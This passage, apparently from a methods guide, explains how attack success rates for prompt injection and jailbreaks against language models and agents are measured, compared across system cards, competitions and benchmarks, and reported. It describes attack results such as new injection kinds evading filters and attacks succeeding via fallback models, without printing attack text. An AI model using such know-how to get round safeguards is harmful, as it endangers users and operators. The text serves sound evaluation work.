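The researchers also proposed averaging the monthly scores, a measure they call the area under time. By this measure, a third detector, based on deep learning, scored 0.64 over two years and DREBIN scored 0.58, although DREBIN did better in the first few months. A buyer going by the best published scores would have chosen MaMaDroid, which came last. Regular retraining helps, but the extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

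Unrepresentative data is common in the wider field. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers published over a decade at the four leading security conferences and found at least some sampling bias in 90% of them. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls they looked for, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances of these pitfalls. Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers as representative examples, not at random, so the 90% isn't an estimate for all security papers.

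One of their experiments shows how such a bias works. Android researchers often combine harmless apps from Google's store with malware that comes mostly from Chinese app stores. The detector DREBIN caught 96.4% of the malware in such a mixture, but only 84.6% when all the apps came from Google's store. Its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a reader could easily overlook the drop in detection. One of the five features DREBIN relied on most to recognize harmless apps was the address of Google's store, so it had partly learned where apps came from.

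Arp and colleagues accept that sampling from the true distribution is sometimes impossible. They recommend building several estimates of it and analyzing each separately, avoiding mixtures of incompatible sources, and discussing the remaining limits openly. An evaluator could calculate an attack success rate under two or three plausible mixes of deployments and publish all the results.

Research on language models also has these problems. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed all 72 papers centered on language models at leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Each paper had at least one of nine pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances of these pitfalls.

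### Why the population does not stay still

The Android detectors got worse over time because malware changed. In language model deployments, the defender's side changes too, including the model itself. Evertz and colleagues warn that providers update models without changing their names, so two evaluators who test "the same model" a few months apart may be testing different ones. In one of their case studies, versions with the same name differed in how well they resisted jailbreaks.

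Operators also patch their systems. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not a problem one solves and then moves on from. A rate measured before a patch may be too high afterward, at least for the attacks the patch was meant to stop.

The mix of deployments can change the population rate even if every deployment stays the same. If email agents in the running example grew from 5% to 15% of deployments, at the expense of plain chats, the population rate would rise from 15% to

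0.60 × 5% + 0.25 × 30% + 0.15 × 80% = 22.5%.

Attackers move toward methods that work. In 2023 the website JailbreakChat let users vote on jailbreaks and listed the most popular first. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs ten months of jailbreaks from the site's archived pages and other sources. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own past decisions largely fixed this, because most jailbreaks changed gradually, but Piet and colleagues warn that the method fails against completely new kinds. They also assumed that attackers weren't trying to get around this detector, and its miss rate would presumably have risen faster if they had been.

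A low attack success rate can become outdated as soon as a new kind of attack appears. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested agents running GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, on the AgentDojo benchmark. Without added defenses, established injections succeeded 0.2% of the time, while a new kind succeeded 49.1% of the time. A filter that detected about a third of the established injections detected none of the new ones. If one attack in ten were of the new kind, the overall rate would rise from 0.2% to 5.1% without any change to the agent.

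Exposure changes too, though a rising count doesn't always mean more attacks. Google scanned successive editions of Common Crawl and found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. On GitHub, the rate of hidden text addressed to AI rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new items between June and September 2026, but mainly because projects were writing to their own agents. There were 15 attacks in June, 11 of them from a single account, then 5, 8 and 4 in the next three months.

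Old attacks can also remain in place. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 GitHub attacks were still online, some in bug reports that the maintainers had closed but agents could still read.

### What a dated rate can still support

An old attack success rate is still evidence about the exact version, configuration and attacks tested. Evertz and colleagues therefore ask researchers to record the precise model version or, where a provider doesn't disclose it, the date of access. If somebody still runs the same downloaded model with the same settings, the old attacks should work about as often as before. Attackers can still use those attacks and may have found better ones, so a high rate from an adaptive test remains a reasonable minimum for what a capable attacker could achieve against that deployment.

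A low rate becomes much less reliable over time, because it holds only until attackers find something better. The 0.2% for established injections was measured correctly, but an operator who took it as an upper limit for future attacks would have been wrong by a factor of about 250 once the new kind appeared.

If an evaluator tests two systems at the same time with the same attacks, the comparison can remain valid after the success rates are out of date. It doesn't remain valid indefinitely, since systems can change order, as DREBIN and the deep-learning detector did. A forecast of compromises needs dates for both the exposure and the success rate. For example, the web figure of 8 pages per million describes October 2025.

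Old results are most useful when the evaluator has kept the old system and the old attacks. In a hypothetical example, a developer measures a success rate of 10% in January and 12% in September, each time with the latest attacks. These rates suggest that the system has become slightly less safe, but testing the January system with the September attacks and the September system with the January attacks could lead to a very different conclusion.

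| | January's attacks | September's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| January's system | 10% | 40% |
| September's system | 2% | 12% |

The new system is much safer against both sets of attacks, but the attacks improved even more. An outside evaluator can run this comparison on a downloaded model. If the model is available only through its provider, the evaluator can make the comparison only while the provider keeps the January version running.

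## Reading and reporting a headline rate

AI developers publish many of their attack success rates in the system cards they release with new models. A typical headline figure is "99.79% robust". Readers may have to piece together which deployments such a figure describes, because the details are scattered through the card and sometimes across several cards.

### The tested version and the version people use

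Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) covers two products with identical model weights. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organizations can use it directly. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, the version most customers can't use, is its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injections.

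It may well hold for Fable 5.1 too, since the extra safeguards target misuse by the user rather than hidden instructions. But the safeguards can change which model responds. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post by paddo (2026), says that a classifier in the earlier Fable 5 routed the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Paddo also says that in Anthropic's attack tests of the 5.1 models, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

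Suppose attacks never succeed on the main model and succeed 20% of the time on the fallback. If 5% of the attacks on a customer's deployment reach the fallback, the success rate is 1%. For a security firm whose work triggers the classifier half the time, the rate could be 10%. A description of the configuration should therefore name any fallback model and include how often it takes over. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same pairing of one model with two sets of safeguards, so the same applies to the November versions.

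OpenAI reports the 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra on its own test of indirect prompt injections. It is the average share of queries on which the model resisted the attack, so the attack success rate is 0.21%. But when OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ChatGPT in October, most paid plans got a different model, GPT-6 Sol, and the free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna. A Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives the results for Sol and Luna on OpenAI's test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* has the figures for the previous generation.

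| Model | Attack success rate on OpenAI's indirect injections |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% |

The rates for the two models in ChatGPT are about 14 and 20 times Astra's. GPT-6 Luna did worse than its predecessor, unless OpenAI changed the test in between. GPT-5.6 Sol has the same figure in the August results and in the September card for Astra, so the test had probably not changed by September.

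OpenAI's jailbreak results for Astra come from attacks on the model itself, without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround it in the product. The results help in judging what would happen if those safeguards failed, but they can't support a claim about users' success rate in jailbreaking ChatGPT, which should be lower.

A developer can also change the configuration late in the process. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI saw that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well and then adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests. A jailbreak rate for GPT-6.2 therefore needs a note on whether OpenAI measured it before or after that adjustment, and GPT-6 Astra's rate may not carry over.

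### Who chose the targets

OpenAI generated the attacks in its own injection test with GPT-Red, a red-teaming model it built. It also trains its models to resist GPT-Red. In the Astra card's section on prompt injection, OpenAI doesn't give the number of test environments, explain how it chose them or specify which product safeguards were on. It refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card for the origin of the test. TechRepublic points out that the percentages are shares of attempts in OpenAI's environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

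The 0.21% is therefore a rate over the queries that OpenAI's attacker makes in OpenAI's environments. The rate is good enough for tracking progress from one OpenAI model to the next, but it doesn't support the claim that one in 500 hidden instructions on the web will succeed against Astra.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a prompt injection competition that had help from government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it and helped design the scenarios, and CAISI contributed to the analysis. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta also helped design the scenarios, and all four had models in the competition. Readers who use the ranking should know this, although nothing suggests that the companies favored their own models.

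Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that use tools, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. Dziemian and colleagues divided all successes by all attempts, so the kinds of agent that entrants attacked more often counted more toward the overall rate. They also turned off the "thinking" feature (extra reasoning before a response) on ten of the 13 models, to make the comparison fairer to models that lack it. A customer who leaves the feature on for one of those ten models is therefore using a configuration that wasn't tested.

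CAISI draws the fairly modest conclusions that entrants broke every model at least once and that they broke some models far more often than others. The competition data support both conclusions for the configurations tested, but they don't show how often an injection would succeed against a scheduling agent that a hospital has built on one of those models.

VentureBeat compared the safety documents of spring 2026 and found prompt injection results for four kinds of agent from Anthropic, one from OpenAI, and none in Google's documents on its Gemini 3 models. Google does describe how it tests in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. The evaluators construct strong injections, then measure their success on a diverse set of conversation histories that the attacker hasn't seen. This resembles a planted web page, where the same text has to work on any visitor.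 The rate then depends on how Google picked the histories.

The abstract of *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that run continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Google can use this setup to separate the effects of changes in the model from the effects of changes in the attacks, if it keeps old versions of both.

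Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition, tests new releases on benchmarks written by its own researchers. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Gemini 4 Neon, one of Google's newest models, and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents readers from judging how closely the items resemble the attacks they expect. Both figures are for jailbreaks, so they don't measure vulnerability to instructions hidden in a document.

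Security vendors have their own reasons for choosing targets. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* promotes its benchmark for its leading attack success rates on every provider's frontier models, and as the only one known to have any successes against Gemini 4 Carbon. The tasks may be realistic, since they imitate long office jobs such as analyzing a bond portfolio. But when a benchmark is promoted for its high success rate, readers should treat that rate as a result on cases that are hard for the defender.

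### Why one model gets different rates

Attack success rates vary partly with the kind of agent, even when the developer does all the testing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, without any safeguards. On an agent that operates a graphical interface, with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attacks had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic published these rates separately. An average of the two single-attempt rates, 8.9%, would have misled users of both agents.

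Two rates that look contradictory can be compatible. For Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's more general benchmark. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of browser deployments, the rule of three would only put the true rate below 2.3%. The 0% behind headlines about a solved problem is therefore consistent with the 2.0%.

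The gap between two attack success rates for GPT-6 Astra is harder to dismiss. Gray Swan tested the model on 1,810 attacks picked from its competitions earlier in the year, covering coding, tool use and computer use. OpenAI reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, averaged over the harmful behaviors tested. In OpenAI's own test, the rate was 0.21% per query.

Repeated attempts explain only part of this. If every attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once

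1 − 0.9979¹⁵ = 3.1%

of the time, and unequal vulnerability would make that figure lower. Working backward, a rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts requires an average of at least 0.59% per attempt, nearly three times OpenAI's figure. The safeguards don't explain the difference either. Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards enabled, which should have lowered the rate.

On OpenAI's test, the attack success rate fell from 3.77% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about 3. One likely reason for the larger relative drop on OpenAI's test is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and then tested it with GPT-Red, whereas Gray Swan's attacks came from people in a competition. The two tests also differ in their scenarios and possibly in how success is judged, and OpenAI doesn't provide enough detail to separate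 these causes.

Neither figure is a rate for a population of deployments. The 8.5% is more relevant to a company worried about skilled attackers, but even that may be too low, because the attacks date from months before Astra's release and their writers couldn't have adapted them to it.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the competition and benchmark rates both come from Gray Swan, so different testers can't explain the gap. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. For the benchmark of "very strong" attacks, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% with a single attempt and 63% with 100 attempts. The competition rate counts everyone's failed attempts, while the benchmark started from attacks already known to be strong. A salesperson or a critic could accurately quote whichever figure suited them.

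### A form for reporting a rate

An evaluator can save readers most of this work by filling in a short form. The example is an invented evaluation of a provider's customer deployments, in which the attacker tries to make the system reveal a planted secret.

| Line | Why readers need it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended population | A rate supports claims only about the deployments it is meant to cover | All deployments of the model on the provider's own service in October 2026 |
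| Source list | Deployments missing from the list had no chance of selection | The provider's logs, grouped by system prompt and tools; customers who forbid logging are missing |
| Selection rule | Weighting requires known chances of selection | Random draws of 160 from 7,000 plain chats, 130 from 2,500 document readers and 60 from 500 email agents |
| Numbers listed, tested and dropped | Dropped targets may be unusually weak or strong | 10,000 listed, 350 drawn, 320 tested; 10 of each kind dropped because the test copy wouldn't run |
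| Configurations | The rate belongs to the whole system | Each customer's own prompt, tools and temperature; provider's filter on; no fallback model; customers' own filters missing |
| Weights | Different weights answer different questions | Every deployment counts once |
| Attempts per target | More attempts mean more chances to succeed | Five, each in a new session, with no revision after a failure |
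| Rate by kind of deployment | Readers can apply their own weights | Plain chats 4%, document readers 28%, email agents 74% |
| Overall rate and interval | Attempts on one deployment are not independent evidence about the others | 13.5% of attempts, with a 95% interval from 11.5% to 15.5% |
| Date | Models, defenses and attacks change | Attacks made November 2–13, 2026, on the model version of October 20 |

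The overall rate uses each kind's share of the list:

0.70 × 4% + 0.25 × 28% + 0.05 × 74% = 2.8% + 7.0% + 3.7% = 13.5%.

Of the 1,600 attempts, 383 succeeded, so an evaluator who didn't weight by use would have reported 24%. The rates for each kind of deployment are useful even to readers who don't care about this provider's mix, because they can reweight them for a different one. If plain chats and document readers each accounted for 40% of use and email agents for 20%, the weighted rate would be about 28%.

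To calculate the interval, the evaluator first works out a separate success rate for each deployment, from its five attempts. Suppose the standard deviation of these rates is 12 points among plain chats, 30 among document readers and 32 among email agents. With sₕ for the standard deviation in a kind, nₕ for the number of deployments tested and wₕ for the kind's share of the list, the standard error is

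√[Σ wₕ² sₕ²/nₕ] = 1.0 percentage point,

which gives the interval of about 2 points either way. Treating the 1,600 attempts as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval, from 12.1% to 14.9%.

The interval doesn't account for the 30 dropped deployments. If every attack on them had failed, the estimate would be about 12%, and if every attack had succeeded, about 19%. Deployments that couldn't be copied for testing could easily differ in vulnerability from the rest, since those with many unusual tools are the hardest to copy. The evaluator should therefore publish this range too, or keep trying to get the missing copies to run.

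A careful summary would be that, in early November, about one in seven single attempts of this kind would have succeeded against a randomly chosen deployment on the list. The evaluation couldn't support a claim about attackers who revise their texts after each failure, because none of its attackers did so.

An evaluator without a list can fill in the same form. The selection rule might be "three public demos we had access to", the weights line would be "none", and any interval would cover only those three demos. The report would still be useful, and these entries would make it hard to quote the result as the model's attack success rate.

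### Signs of trouble

Readers can spot some problems without the raw data, such as a test that uses only one default configuration. OpenAI gives an example from a test without attackers, in which agents worked in office applications and sometimes caused unintended outcomes. With no policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, this happened in 18.8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. With the policy, which is the default for users, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. The older model looks more than five times as risky as the newer one without the policy, but less than three times as risky with it. If a card reports results for only one configuration, its error bars can't include this variation.

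Targets that disappear after testing are another bad sign, and counting often reveals them. Dziemian and colleagues describe 41 scenarios but disclose that their final results omit a first wave containing four of them. OpenAI also disclosed that it removed easy prompts from its GPT-5.2 jailbreak test. Removing easy cases can greatly raise the rate. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed and the evaluator drops 600 that never worked on any model, the rate rises from 5% to 12.5%. Dropping successful attacks as "unrealistic" lowers the rate. When the number of targets described differs from the number in the results, readers should look for a rule that the evaluator set before seeing the outcomes.

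If an evaluator publishes the separate rates as well as the average, readers can easily spot an unweighted average over very different targets and try other weights. For Claude Opus 4.6, giving the coding environment 90% of the weight and the graphical interface 10% lowers the single-attempt average from 8.9% to 1.8%. When plausible weights change a figure that much, the separate rates are more informative than any average. If the evaluator publishes only the average, readers can't make this check and should be reluctant to apply the figure to a particular deployment.

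Readers should also check whether the test changed between two versions of a model. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, but noted that its assessment partly used a new benchmark. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them. One of these, on connectors (links to outside services), was the only injection test VentureBeat listed for GPT-5.5 in the spring. Comparing that old score with Astra's 99.79% would mix results from two different tests.

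Replacing a worn-out test is reasonable if the developer also runs the old model on the new one, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Even then, OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. Comparisons between companies also need care. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% both come from Gray Swan benchmarks that allow 15 attempts, but Gray Swan plans to renew its attacks every quarter. A buyer would need to know whether both models faced the same edition of the attacks, with comparable safeguards on, before concluding that Opus 5 is four times as safe.
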